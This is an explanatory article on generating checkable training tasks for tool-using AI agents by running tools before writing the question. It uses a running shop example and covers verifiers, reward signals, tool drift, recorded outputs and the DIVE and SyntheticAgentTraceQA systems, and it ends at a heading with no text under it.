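# Generating Training Tasks for Tool-Using AI Agents by Running the Tools First

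## What a checkable agent task consists of, and why the order of generation matters

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can look up a record, query a web service, run code or change a database entry, and it chooses each step based on what the last one returned. Developers train agents on large numbers of practice tasks. People cannot write nearly enough of them, so language models write many of them. A practice task is useful only if the agent can solve it with the tools it has and a program can check the result. Machine-written tasks often fail on one of these counts. Execution-first generation is a family of methods meant to prevent this by reversing the usual order. A generator runs real tools first, then writes the question, taking both the question and its answer from what the tools returned.

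### How an agent works with tools

A tool is a function with a name and a description of the arguments it takes. Often it is an API, an interface through which programs use an outside service. A tool call runs the function with particular arguments, and the tool output is what it returns. In an agent, the model receives the question and the tool descriptions and writes a call. A surrounding program executes the call and adds the output to the model's input. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another call. The execution trace is the ordered record of the tools called, their arguments and their outputs. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) writes it as τ = [(T₁, x₁, y₁), …, (Tₘ, xₘ, yₘ)], where each T is a tool, x its arguments and y its output.

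Suppose a shop gives an agent three tools, and someone asks how much the customer Ana Ruiz spent, in US dollars, on the orders she kept. This trace is enough to answer:

| Tool call | Tool output |
|---|---|
| find_customer("Ana Ruiz") | C17 |
| list_orders(C17) | 40 euros; 60 euros (returned); 90 euros |
| get_rate("EUR", "USD") | 1.10 |

The agent cannot write the call to list_orders until find_customer has returned, because the customer number C17 is not in the question. It could ask for the exchange rate at any point. Once it has all the outputs, it leaves out the order that Ruiz sent back and computes (40 + 90) × 1.10 = 143.00.

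### The parts of a task

For questions like this one, *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a question, a reference answer and a toolset, which is the set of tools available to the agent for that task. The reference answer, here 143.00, is the stored result that a program compares with the agent's result.

The definition assumes that the data behind the tools stays the same. If Ruiz returns another order tomorrow, the same calls will give different outputs and 143.00 will be wrong. The data that tools read and change is the environment state, and a saved copy of it is a snapshot. A complete task therefore also includes an initial state. The initial state matters most when the agent has to change something, such as cancel an order, because there may be no answer to compare. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), a task consists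 of an instruction, a starting database state, a verifier and a solution program, which is code that solves the task from that starting state.

A verifier is the program or model that decides whether an agent's result passes. In that system, it is a Python function that takes the database's initial and current states, along with the agent's answer if there is one, and outputs pass or fail. For the Ruiz question, it only has to compare two numbers. Even then, it can pass a wrong result (a false acceptance) or fail a correct one (a false rejection). For example, a program that compares text character by character would reject "$143" if the expected answer were 143.00.

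Whether such a task is good depends on two properties. First, it must be solvable with the given tools, meaning that at least one sequence of calls to them, starting from the given state, returns enough information to answer the question. Second, the reference answer must follow from the tool outputs by a definite calculation, without relying on a language model's memory or guesswork.

A task can have either property without the other. Without get_rate, 143.00 is still the right answer, but the agent has no tool that supplies the rate. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) deliberately removes critical tools from solvable tasks to test whether agents notice. People checked 283 of the altered tasks and confirmed that over 94% were infeasible; the rest could presumably still be solved another way. Whether a question is solvable therefore depends on the toolset. In the opposite case, get_rate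 is available but the stored reference answer is 209.00, which wrongly counts the returned order. The agent can solve this task, but the verifier will reject the correct answer.

### What the check is for

Developers use the check in two ways. One is to select demonstrations. A strong "teacher" model attempts each task, and developers discard every trace whose final result fails the check, which is called rejection sampling. They then train a smaller model to imitate the remaining traces, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

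The other use is reinforcement learning, where the model in training attempts the task itself, usually several times over, and the verifier's verdict becomes the reward: 1 for a pass, 0 for a fail. Because a program can compute it, researchers call this a verifiable reward. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, give the formula for the advantage of attempt i, the number that sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages it:

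Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / (std(r₁, …, r_G) + ε)

Here r is the reward, G is the number of attempts, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

In rejection sampling, an unsolvable task mainly wastes the teacher's time. No trace passes, provided the verifier is sound, and the task is dropped. In reinforcement learning, all eight attempts earn 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0, and the model learns nothing. The model also learns nothing from tasks it always solves. *LEGO-RL* (2026), on training coding agents, describes both cases, with zero and eight successes in eight attempts. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, found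 that up to 80% of tasks gave no learning signal, mostly because the model already solved them every time.

So neither a missing signal nor repeated failure shows that a task is unsolvable. In *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026), the untrained model failed all three attempts on 17 of 20 hard benchmark tasks, and the rewards alone could not distinguish very hard tasks from impossible ones. To check that their own synthetic tasks were solvable, the researchers ran a reference solution for each with the same tools and grader that training would use, and required a score of at least 0.99. Rerunning a stored solution from the initial state to see whether it gives the same result is called a replay.

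A wrong reference answer does more damage, because the check then penalizes correct behavior. If the stored answer is 209.00, rejection sampling discards every demonstration that leaves out the returned order and keeps those that include it. In reinforcement learning, suppose three of eight attempts count the returned order. Those three mistaken attempts each get an advantage of about +1.29 and the five correct ones about −0.77, so training moves the model toward the mistake.

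Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured how much wrong answers in training data hurt a model. They trained a mathematics model entirely on wrong answers that a model had produced, and it scored 8–10% lower across benchmarks than the same model trained on clean data. Its pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, fell below that of the untrained model for every k above 1. In a second experiment, closer to tool use, they took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and corrected by hand the 372 that contained errors. Models trained on the original examples were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

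Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning tolerates bad rewards quite well. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, randomly flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a model's score on a mathematics test by less than four points. Gupta and Joshi attribute the disagreement to the kind of error. Random flips mostly slow learning, while wrong answers that match the model's own mistakes lower accuracy steadily as their share grows. A careless task generator seems more likely to produce the second kind, because if one language model overlooks the returned order when it writes the reference answer, another may well overlook it when it attempts the task.

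### Which comes first, the question or the tool calls

Inspecting tasks after they are made can catch some of this. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a process in which several agents attempt each new task and another agent then looks for faults in the environment, factual errors and mismatches between the task description and what the grader tests. The number of faults left to find depends on how the generator makes its tasks.

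Query-first generation means writing the question first and then finding out whether the tools can answer it. The best-known early example is *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which used 16,464 real APIs collected from an online marketplace. ChatGPT was given the documentation for a few related APIs at a time and wrote instructions that would need them. The prompt told it to "generate random information for required parameters", such as addresses and coordinates, and to make up a company name where one was needed. In the shop, a model working this way might ask what Maria Keller spent in pounds without knowing whether the shop has a customer by that name.

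ChatGPT did not try to solve the instructions with real calls until after they were written. It could stop by giving a final answer or by calling a function named "Finish by Giving Up". It found a solution path for 126,486 of the nearly 200,000 instructions. Some of the rest may have been solvable, since a search can fail on a solvable task. In a preliminary test, ChatGPT passed 35.3% of instructions with a simple search and 63.8% with the more thorough one that Qin and colleagues adopted.

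Instructions that survived could still be unsolvable. *Quality Matters* (Iskander, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) audited the released training data with an automatic judge and flagged 18.2% of instructions as unsolvable with the tools supplied. One asked for a new temporary email address when the tools could only list email domains and fetch a message by its number. The 18.2% figure is approximate, because on 50 hand-labelled examples the judge caught 78% of the unsolvable instructions, and 70% of those it flagged were actually unsolvable. A model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples that passed all the audit's filters, which also covered vague instructions and faulty calls, solved 54% of a cleaned test set, compared with 45% for the same model trained on the original 73,000.

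There was also no reference answer to check against. The marketplace's APIs could change over time, so the same call might later return something different, and an instruction could have many valid solutions. Qin and colleagues therefore judged it infeasible to fix a correct solution path for each test instruction. They had ChatGPT grade the results instead, and its judgments of whether a result passed matched those of human graders 87.1% of the time. That was good enough for comparing models in 2023, but used as a reward, those judgments would have disagreed with human graders about one time in eight.

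Another approach replaces the real tools with a language model, which reads a tool's description and makes up a plausible output for each call. A developer can then have as many tools as descriptions. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) argues for this approach, and Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *SynthTools*, built 73,883 such tools, after filtering out those that a model could not imitate reliably. The characteristic failure is inconsistency. A model simulating list_orders may report 40, 60 and 90 euros while the generator is writing the task and different amounts when the agent practises on it, so that the expected answer, 143.00, no longer follows from the data the agent sees. Calls that change data are especially hard to imitate. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, gave seven leading models the stored data, the call and the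 tool's source code. With extended reasoning turned off, the models predicted the resulting data correctly for only 10–23% of such calls.

Execution-first generation keeps real tools and runs them before a language model writes the question. The generator looks up Ana Ruiz, lists her orders, and fetches the rate, and the model then writes a question whose answer is in these outputs. Chen and colleagues work in this order, as do Ouajdi and colleagues, whose generator produced 2,587 valid traces and 616 invalid ones. Each valid trace gave rise to three questions of differing difficulty. The invalid traces used some computation but produced no questions, whereas a query-first system might have turned them into questions that looked reasonable.

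The weak point is now the wording of the question, because a language model still writes it around the numbers the tools return. If the model leaves out the phrase about the orders she kept, an agent that reads the question literally will answer 209.00 and fail. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) raises a subtler objection, that tasks made from successful traces favor "happy paths", in which nothing goes wrong. An agent that practises only on these will seldom meet a payment refused for lack of funds, or have to find another way to the goal. Part of the criticism concerns generators that never execute the calls, and that part does not apply here. The bias toward success does apply, since a generator that discards every failed call also discards any refusal an agent might have learned from.

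## Tools and data that return the same result each time

An execution-first generator takes the reference answer from what the tools return when it creates the task. Agents may attempt the task months later, and comparing their answers with the reference is fair only if the same calls still return the same results. For Ana Ruiz's orders, the generator stored 143.00, based on a rate of 1.10 dollars per euro. If the rate later rises to 1.12, an agent that solves the task correctly will get (40 + 90) × 1.12 = 145.60, and the verifier will mark it wrong.

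In reinforcement learning, this can waste attempts and also train the model to use figures from its training text instead of calling the tool. Suppose seven of eight attempts look up the rate, while one skips get_rate and uses 1.10, a figure from the training text. Only that attempt passes, so it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38.

### Why the same call can return something else

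Exchange rates, stock prices, weather reports and search results are all live data. Questions can also depend on the current date. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a task that asks for morning train tickets from Beijing to Shanghai "for next Wednesday". Keeping this task stable requires fixing the date as well as saving a copy of the timetable, because the agent looks up today's date with another tool and would otherwise soon ask for a Wednesday that the saved timetable does not cover.

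A tool may list its results in a different order each time, because many databases don't guarantee an order unless the query specifies one. This doesn't affect a sum over all of Ruiz's orders, but it matters if the tool also truncates long lists. If list_orders returns two orders per page, an agent that reads only the first page might see the orders for 40 and 90 euros in one attempt and reach 143.00 by luck, then see those for 40 and 60 euros in the next.

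The number of calls also causes variation. Chen and colleagues' reinforcement learning run for DIVE took 100 steps with a batch size of 512, or at least 51,200 attempts. At about 11 calls each, the average in DIVE's demonstrations, that is more than half a million calls, many of them at the same time. Services often refuse requests that arrive too fast, and the agent then gets an error where the generator got data. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, had this problem while building tests for agents from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. In an early trial, they lost nine of ten recorded Wikipedia runs to rate limits triggered by their own requests. They later arranged the work so that no server received two requests at once.

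Parallel attempts at a task also need separate copies of the data, because changes made in one attempt can interfere with the others. If eight attempts at "cancel Ruiz's last order" use the same database, the first one cancels the order and the other seven have nothing to cancel.

Calling a tool twice may expose a bug that makes its output erratic, but repeated calls won't reveal one that produces the same wrong output every time.

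### How often outputs change

The marketplace APIs that Qin and colleagues collected for *ToolLLM* in 2023 soon became unreliable. *StableToolBench*, published in March 2024, reports that only 44.4% of calls to them succeeded. Most of the other calls failed because the API was unavailable, and some because the caller lacked authorization. Deliberately disabling more of the working tools lowered agents' scores considerably, so a score partly depended on which services were available that day.

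Newer tools do not seem more stable. For *MCPEvol-Bench*, published in July 2026, Liu and colleagues tested remotely hosted MCP servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They also examined the published versions of 515 servers and found that, by the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. Going back to an old version often did not help, because many no longer ran.

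Drift, where a working tool starts to return different results for the same call, is harder to notice than a dead service. Kamiński and colleagues measured it in July 2026 by repeating the calls in 246 recorded execution traces against the live servers and comparing the results with the recordings. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% returned the same result and 67% returned a different one. Only 0.4% of calls broke for reasons the researchers could trace to a changed interface or missing data. Another 320 failed for unknown reasons. Even if all of those failures were permanent, at most 26% of calls would have broken.

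The rate depended heavily on the subject:

| Domain | Completed calls | Same result as recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | 29 | 90% |
| Finance and markets | 74 | 58% |
| Law and compliance | 432 | 26% |
| Government statistics | 61 | 25% |
| Science and health | 47 | 19% |
| All 12 domains | 938 | 33% |

The overall figure depends heavily on law and compliance, which supplied 46% of the calls, mostly from one publisher's servers. The share of reference answers that would be wrong could be lower than two-thirds, because a result can change in a part that doesn't affect the answer. For example, if Ruiz changes her phone number, find_customer may return a different record, but she has still spent 143 dollars.

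A stricter count gives a much lower number. *ProbeID* (2026) first made each call three times to measure how much a tool's output normally varied, then counted only changes beyond that. After 24 hours, 4 of 59 tools had drifted. The researchers had to reinstall four servers before a second round at 22 days, and three more tools then behaved differently, even though the servers' version numbers were the same. They could not identify the cause because they had recorded the version numbers but had not saved everything installed with the servers. A developer who wants to restore the same tool should therefore save the whole installation.

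An update can also change what a call does without making the call invalid. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares how two versions of GitHub's MCP server handle a call to create a repository that gives only its name. Version 1.3.0 made the repository public, and version 1.4.0 made it private. A verifier that compares the final state with a stored one would therefore fail an agent that made exactly the same call as the generator, but after the update. Setting "private" to true in the call avoided the problem, because both versions then made the repository private.

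### Screening live tools

The simplest way to get consistent results is to test live tools and keep the reliable ones. Chen and colleagues collected public APIs and ran unit tests on each, using small programs that call a tool and check its response. The tests covered correctness, concurrency safety (whether simultaneous calls interfere with each other) and response consistency (whether a repeated call gives the same response). They kept 373 tools: 169 for finance, 89 for medicine, 61 for biology, 50 for academic research and four for general use. They do not say how many tests a tool had to pass.

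Screening of this kind deals with erratic tools, many bugs and some problems caused by parallel calls. It cannot rule out drift, because a tool can give the same answer twice in one minute and a different one next month. Some of the 373 tools avoid this problem. For example, a tool that translates a DNA sequence into a protein computes its output from its arguments alone, so the output changes only if someone changes the code. But Chen and colleagues class 299 as retrieval tools, which fetch data from outside sources, and DIVE calls the live versions when it makes tasks.

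One of DIVE's sample tasks describes a Stanford computer scientist who has exactly 260 publications with at least ten citations each, and between 65,000 and 66,000 citations in total. It then asks for the title of one of this person's papers. That title will remain the correct answer, but the citation counts will change, and before long the description will fit nobody. An agent might still identify the researcher from the other clues, such as a most-cited work from 1981, but this drift gradually makes the task harder to solve, perhaps impossible.

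If a tool accepts a date, specifying one keeps the answer from changing over time. The question in another DIVE sample is about a fund's holdings "as of December 31, 2023", which should be the same whenever the agent looks them up. The same fix works for the exchange-rate task. The generator calls get_rate("EUR", "USD", "2026-06-01"), gets 1.10, and asks how much Ruiz spent at the June 1, 2026 rate. An agent that looks up that day's rate still gets 1.10 after the current rate moves to 1.12, so its answer of 143.00 passes.

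This works only if the service keeps old rates and does not revise them, and it keeps only the rate constant. If Ruiz sends back the 90-euro order in July, list_orders will show two returned orders, and it has no date argument to exclude the later return. To make every tool return results as of a chosen date, a developer needs data that include a history of changes. *ChurnBench* (2026) provides this, though only for an invented company. A simulator plays out the company's activity day by day, writes every change to a ledger, and never deletes anything from it. The agent sees the sum of all changes up to a chosen moment, and a program works out the correct answer for the same moment.

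### Generated tools over a stored database

A developer can download data once and build tools on top of it, instead of looking for services whose results don't change. *Agent-World* (2026) does this for 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools, or about ten per environment. Each environment is a database plus the tools that read and change it. A research agent searches the web for data on a topic, such as the subject of an existing MCP server. It saves the data in a structured form and expands the database over several rounds. A coding agent then writes the tools.

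The exchange rate now sits in a table, and get_rate reads 1.10 from it whatever the currency market does. Only tools can change the data, so restoring a snapshot undoes the effects of any attempt. If each attempt starts from a restored snapshot, and parallel attempts use separate copies, every agent starts with the same orders as the generator. The tools also avoid the rate limits of outside services. The remaining variation comes from the tools' code. A tool that lists "orders from the last 30 days" will give different results next month if it reads the computer's clock, and a query without a fixed order may return its rows in a different order each time.

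The snapshot has to include everything the task refers to. Kamiński and colleagues report that some of their otherwise valid tasks failed because they mentioned a table or file that was missing when the agent attempted them. They propose creating each task's data together with the task.

The larger risk with generated tools is that they are wrong. In *Agent-World*, the coding agent writes a set of tests along with each tool. *Agent-World* keeps a tool if it compiles and passes more than half of its tests, and keeps an environment if it has at least one valid tool and one valid test. This bar is low enough to let faulty tools through. Suppose list_orders contains a bug that drops the last order whenever a customer has more than two. If three of its five tests use customers with one or two orders, it passes 60% of the tests and is kept. For Ruiz, it lists the 40-euro order and the returned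 60-euro order but omits the 90-euro order. Every run of the calls then produces the same wrong reference answer, 40 × 1.10 = 44.00.

How much harm this does depends on the other tools. If list_orders is the only way to see the orders, an agent in training gets the same incomplete list as the generator, answers 44.00 and passes. The harm is small, because the agent has still practiced reading a tool's output and calculating with it. But if another tool fetches single orders by number, a careful agent might use it, find the missing 90 euros and answer 143.00. The verifier would then reject the correct answer, and training would favor less careful attempts.

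Raising the threshold to 100% would catch this bug, but not errors that the tool and its tests share. The same coding agent writes both, so if it misunderstands what counts as a returned order, the tool can pass every test and still be wrong. A strict threshold would also reject sound tools when the tests contain mistakes, which may be why *Agent-World* requires a tool to pass only a majority of its tests. Using tests written by a different model, or comparing the tool's output with the rows in the database, would be a better check than requiring a higher pass rate on the tool's own tests.

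### Recorded outputs

Many tools do not need a database. If an agent can only read from a tool, a developer can save the tool's responses during generation and give the agent those same responses later. Ouajdi and colleagues do this for the music-search tools they take from the *ToolLLM* collection. The agent calls a local wrapper, which returns a saved response instead of a new one from the API.

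Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSpace*, decide for each environment how much they need to store. They start from recorded tool calls, group the tools into 804 environments and distinguish three types:

- **Operation environments** contain tools that create, change or delete something. They get a full database, which a research agent builds in the same way as in *Agent-World*. Dong and colleagues keep the environment only if it passes unit tests and checks that its data change as they should.
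- **State-query environments** contain tools that look at stored data without changing them, such as one that lists the files in a Google Drive folder. The recorded outputs already show part of the data, so Dong and colleagues reconstruct the initial snapshot from them.
- **Stateless environments** contain tools that depend on no stored data belonging to the environment, such as web search. When a call matches a recorded one, the agent gets the recorded output.

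Only 181 of the 804 environments can change their own data, so most need no invented database. A tool is "stateless" if nothing the agent does should affect its next result. A stateless tool such as web search can still return different results at different times, and recording its results makes them constant. In the shop, get_rate would presumably count as stateless. The generator saves the call get_rate("EUR", "USD") with its output, 1.10, so an agent that makes this call after the rate has changed still gets 1.10 and reaches 143.00.

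Operation environments need more than recordings, because the same call should sometimes return a different result. After an agent cancels an order, list_orders has to show the cancellation, but a saved reply would still show the old list. ToolSpace runs the tools in these environments on real data and saves a snapshot after every call while making a task. If a call fails, or the data do not change as expected, the generator restores the previous snapshot and tries another call. Before accepting a task, it replays the whole sequence from the initial snapshot.

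Recordings cover only the calls someone has already made. An agent might instead call get_rate("USD", "EUR"), planning to divide by the result. This would also solve the task, but the generator never made that call, so there is no recorded reply to return. In the scored runs of *DynamicMCPBench*, such a call produces an error. Kamiński and colleagues accept arguments close to the recorded ones, and they allow extra calls and calls in a different order, but a solution that departs entirely from the recorded calls still fails. They chose to use recordings because scores on live servers would depend on the day of the test. In training, the same choice rewards an agent for solving tasks the way the generator did. The harm is probably small for a task like this one, because an agent that gets an error can try again with the arguments swapped. It is probably greater for open-ended web research,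 where two agents seldom type the same search.

### Tools that a language model imitates

A language model can imitate a tool and reply to any call, including calls that nobody has recorded, but its replies can be inconsistent. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* why this inconsistency is especially bad for reinforcement learning. Suppose two attempts make the same call at the same point but get different replies, and one attempt then succeeds while the other fails. Training encourages the call in the first attempt and discourages the same call in the second.

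For each task, the SYNTHAGENT system keeps a record of every tool call and its reply. When an agent makes a new call, the model that imitates the tools looks for an equivalent one in the record. If it finds one, it repeats the earlier reply. Otherwise it makes up a reply and adds it to the record. The calls do not have to match letter for letter, so get_rate("euro", "dollar") should get the same reply as get_rate("EUR", "USD").

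The record stays short because each task has its own small set of tools, 4.1 on average. Sixteen attempts with ten calls each could produce at most 160 entries, and the average after training was 30.1. The record therefore fits in the imitating model's prompt, and the system needs no separate search. The imitating model doesn't seem to need to be strong. In a trial with 5,000 tasks, one with 235 billion parameters gave no better training results than one with 30 billion. Lyu and colleagues report that the record makes training much more stable, but they did not train a model without it for comparison.

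The record only ensures that repeating the same call gets the same reply. Whether replies to different calls agree depends on the model, so list_orders could report an order of 90 euros while a tool that fetches single orders reports 95. The record also contains only the tool and its arguments, not the state of the data. If one attempt cancels an order and then calls list_orders, the record may supply the list from before the cancellation. ToolSpace avoids this by using a real database wherever tools can change something.

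These gaps matter less in SYNTHAGENT than they would for the Ruiz question, because SYNTHAGENT's tasks have no fixed answer. A language model grades each attempt against a list of goals, required questions to the user and forbidden actions. In one task, the agent must assemble a family newsletter, and the goals include transcribing a voice message and finding a suitable quotation, which can be any plausible one. But a question about money needs a particular number, and SYNTHAGENT fills its record only as agents make calls, so the first call for the exchange rate would determine the right answer.

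A generator could avoid this problem by running real tools first and recording their outputs before any agent starts. The call get_rate("EUR", "USD") would then always return 1.10, and the model would have to make up replies only to calls the generator had not made. If an agent requested the reverse rate, the model could calculate 0.909 from the recorded 1.10, whereas a plain recording would return an error.

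## Running tools first and deriving the question from their outputs

Once its tools give repeatable results, a generator can start making calls. It needs a way to choose them, because most random sequences of calls produce nothing useful, and a language model to turn the outputs into a question and an answer. Chen and colleagues, based mainly at Fudan University and the AI company MiniMax, published DIVE in March 2026. In DIVE, an agent explores with the tools, and a second model writes the question from what the agent finds.

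### What DIVE starts with

Each task begins with a random draw from three collections. One holds seeds, the names of specific things, such as the drug erlotinib. Chen and colleagues used a language model to extract about 5,000 seeds per domain from Wikipedia, medical and biological databases, and stock exchange listings. Without seeds, a model tends to return to a few common topics.

Another collection holds the 373 tools that passed screening. DIVE draws 15 to 50 that suit the seed's domain and shuffles their order. The last collection holds example questions from 22 existing benchmarks, without answers or traces. DIVE draws three to five of these to show the generator what form a question can take. For example, "what percentage of orders in 2023 were shipped to California?" shows a pattern where the agent fetches data and then calculates.

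### The loop

DIVE then alternates between two steps:

Eₖ = F_col(Qₖ₋₁, Eₖ₋₁ | T)

(Qₖ, Aₖ) = F_der(Qₖ₋₁, Eₖ | X)

In the collection step, an agent runs real tools and adds their outputs to the evidence. In the derivation step, a model writes a question and answer from that evidence. The inputs after the vertical bar stay the same in every round.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| k | The number of the round | 1, 2, 3 |
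| T | The toolset drawn for this task | find_customer, list_orders, get_rate and others |
| X | The example questions | The question about California |
| Q₀ | The seed, which stands in for a question at the start | "Ana Ruiz" |
| Eₖ | All tool calls so far, each paired with its output; E₀ is empty | list_orders(C17) paired with the three orders |
| Qₖ, Aₖ | The question and reference answer after round k | See below |
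| F_col | The collector, an agent that calls tools | |
| F_der | The generator, a model that writes the question and answer | |

In the first round, the collector might look up Ana Ruiz and list her orders, so E₁ contains two pairs. The generator could then ask how many euros she spent on the orders she kept, with A₁ = 130. In the second round, the collector receives this question and the earlier findings to guide its search, and is told to look further without repeating itself. It calls get_rate, which adds a third pair in E₂. The generator uses this new result to change the question to ask for US dollars, with A₂ = 143.00.

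DIVE runs three rounds, with up to six tool-calling steps in each. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 plays both roles. As generator, it works in a single pass and calls no tools. It is instructed to give a short answer taken only from actual tool results and, from the second round on, to write a more challenging question. DIVE keeps the last question and answer with the whole toolset, so an agent that later attempts the task has to pick out the few useful tools from as many as 50.

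### One of DIVE's tasks, part by part

A two-part sample finance task shows what three rounds can produce. The agent must first search the December 31, 2023 holdings of a Chinese investment fund, 001753.OF, for medical diagnostics companies founded before 2000 with a "stock float ratio" below 0.03, and find the holding among them with the highest market value.

The other half concerns the ten most traded stocks on December 20, 2024, in Stock Connect, which links the Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hong Kong exchanges. Among these, the agent must find a semiconductor company with more than 1.1 billion yuan in trades, "innovation" in its Chinese name, and a stock code that starts with the same three digits as the first company's.

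Chen and colleagues print the toolset, the question and the answer, but not the tool outputs. The names of the 28 tools still indicate where most parts must have come from:

| Part of the task | Probable source |
|---|---|
| The fund's holdings, their market values and float ratios | fund_portfolio |
| The ten most traded stocks and the amounts traded | stock_hsgt_top10 |
| Each company's industry, founding year, and Chinese and English names | Mostly web search and browsing, since no tool in the set appears to supply company profiles |
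| The shared first three digits and the shared exchange | A comparison of the two stock codes |

The reference answer has three parts. The diagnostics company's code, 603658.SH, would be in the output of fund_portfolio. GigaDevice Semiconductor (Beijing) Inc. would be in the trading list under its Chinese name, and its English name would come from the web. The founding year, 1998, probably also came from the web.

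Tool outputs can support every part of this question, but the question as a whole is contrived. Nobody would look for a chip maker whose stock code resembles that of a diagnostics company. The generator was instructed to make the question harder, and the matching digits let it join two unrelated sets of findings. The question also reveals part of the answer by asking the agent to check that the chip maker's English name contains "Semiconductor". The reference answer gives GigaDevice's English name, as the question asks, but labels it the "Chinese company name". A sensible verifier would ignore the label, but the error shows that the writing step can introduce mistakes even when the tools return correct data.

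### What more rounds add

To see what the extra rounds contribute, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, attempt 4,000 tasks as they stood after one, two and three rounds:

| | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 66.8% | 51.1% | 41.2% |
| Tool calls per task | 4.6 | 7.5 | 10.1 |
| Different tools per task | 1.89 | 2.24 | 3.15 |
| Share of the tool pool used | 58.2% | 74.3% | 92.2% |
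| Different sequences of calls | 892 | 1,321 | 2,348 |

They conclude that later rounds make tasks harder and more varied, which is probably right, but the figures overstate it somewhat. After three rounds there were 2,348 different sequences of calls, but the model solved only about 1,650 tasks, so the count must include failed attempts. A model that doesn't know how to solve a task will also make more calls and try more tools. The drop in tasks solved is ambiguous too, because the generator rewrites the answer in every round and could get it wrong each time.

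### Planning the calls before running them

SyntheticAgentTraceQA, a July 2026 system by Ouajdi and colleagues, plans the tool calls in advance. A language model first builds a catalog of the tools. It assigns each tool to one of six classes, such as matchers, which turn a name into an identifier, and retrievers, which fetch data about the named entity. For each input, it records whether the value defines the task, comes from an earlier tool, sets a time period or is just a setting. It also collects real values from the data, such as Ana Ruiz's name, so the system does not have to invent them the way *ToolLLM* did.

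A language model then writes an abstract workflow, which is a graph of one to six blocks. Each block specifies a class of tool and the earlier blocks it depends on. For the shop, the workflow could have three blocks: a matcher, a retriever that depends on the matcher, and a second retriever that depends on no other block. The workflow does not yet specify particular tools or values for customers, orders or exchange rates.

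Next, a depth-first search fills each block with an actual tool. It goes through the blocks in order, tries one tool at a time, and goes back to try another when it gets stuck. A tool fits if

P_flow(Tᵢ) ⊆ V_visible

Here Tᵢ is the tool under consideration, P_flow(Tᵢ) is the set of inputs it requires from earlier tools, and V_visible is the set of data fields returned by the tools chosen so far. Suppose the shop also has a matcher called find_product, and the search tries it first. V_visible then contains a product number, but list_orders doesn't fit because it requires a customer number. If no other retriever fits either, the search goes back and tries find_customer, and then list_orders fits. The search compares fields by the meaning and type recorded in the catalog, because two tools may use different names for the same thing.

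The system then runs the tools. It fills in the values, passes outputs to later calls, and can pick new values if a call fails. It discards a trace if any call still fails or returns nothing usable. A language model then checks whether each remaining trace makes sense, such as whether its dates are consistent. The model cannot check whether the trace answers the question, because the question has not been written yet.

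Ouajdi and colleagues discarded 616 (19.2%) of the traces they built from 676 workflows. They do not report separately how many failed when run and how many the model rejected, and the figure excludes combinations that the search had already ruled out. They report that in Toucan, a 2025 system that generates tasks directly for real MCP servers, only 15% of traces were valid and an accepted trace cost $0.12, compared with $0.05 in their own system. The saving seems plausible, since searching a catalog costs little and catches many bad combinations before anything runs. But the two systems use different tools and filters, so the gap in valid traces does not measure the benefit of running tools first.

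For each valid trace, the language model writes three questions. The basic version lists the steps: find Ana Ruiz, add up the orders she did not return, and convert the total to dollars. The intermediate version leaves some steps for the agent to infer. The challenging version gives only a broad goal, perhaps "How valuable a customer is Ana Ruiz, in dollars?" All three are based on the same calls. This is an easy way to get variety, but the harder questions here are mostly vaguer. An agent could reasonably answer the last version with 209.00, the value of everything Ruiz ordered, or with an estimate of what she will spend next year.

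### An exploring agent or a planned workflow

DIVE's collector chooses each call after seeing the previous output. If Ruiz's order list shows an unusual return, the collector can look into it, so the question can be about something nobody planned. In SyntheticAgentTraceQA, a language model chooses the shape of the workflow, the search chooses the tools, and the execution program chooses the values. An unusual result might appear in the question, but it cannot lead to a new call.

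Planning lets a developer ask for tasks with exactly five steps and know which output feeds which argument. DIVE does not record these dependencies. To study them in agents' solutions, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 infer them afterwards.

DIVE's tasks are probably more varied than SyntheticAgentTraceQA's, though nobody seems to have measured both systems in the same way. DIVE's 48,000 training demonstrations contain 25,084 different sequences of calls. They also use 46,398 different toolsets, but this is weaker evidence of variety because a random draw of 15 to 50 tools from a large pool will rarely repeat. SyntheticAgentTraceQA's 7,761 questions come from 2,587 traces, and its tools cover four areas: finance, research projects, supply chains and music. Ouajdi and colleagues report a score of 0.50 on an automatic measure of how much questions differ in meaning, compared with 0.39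 for Toucan.

Zeng and colleagues object that successful traces leave out refusals, and this objection applies to both DIVE and SyntheticAgentTraceQA. DIVE's tools only fetch or process data, so its collector will rarely encounter a rule that blocks a request, such as a quota or an approval requirement. SyntheticAgentTraceQA discards any trace in which a call fails.

### Extending a question one step at a time

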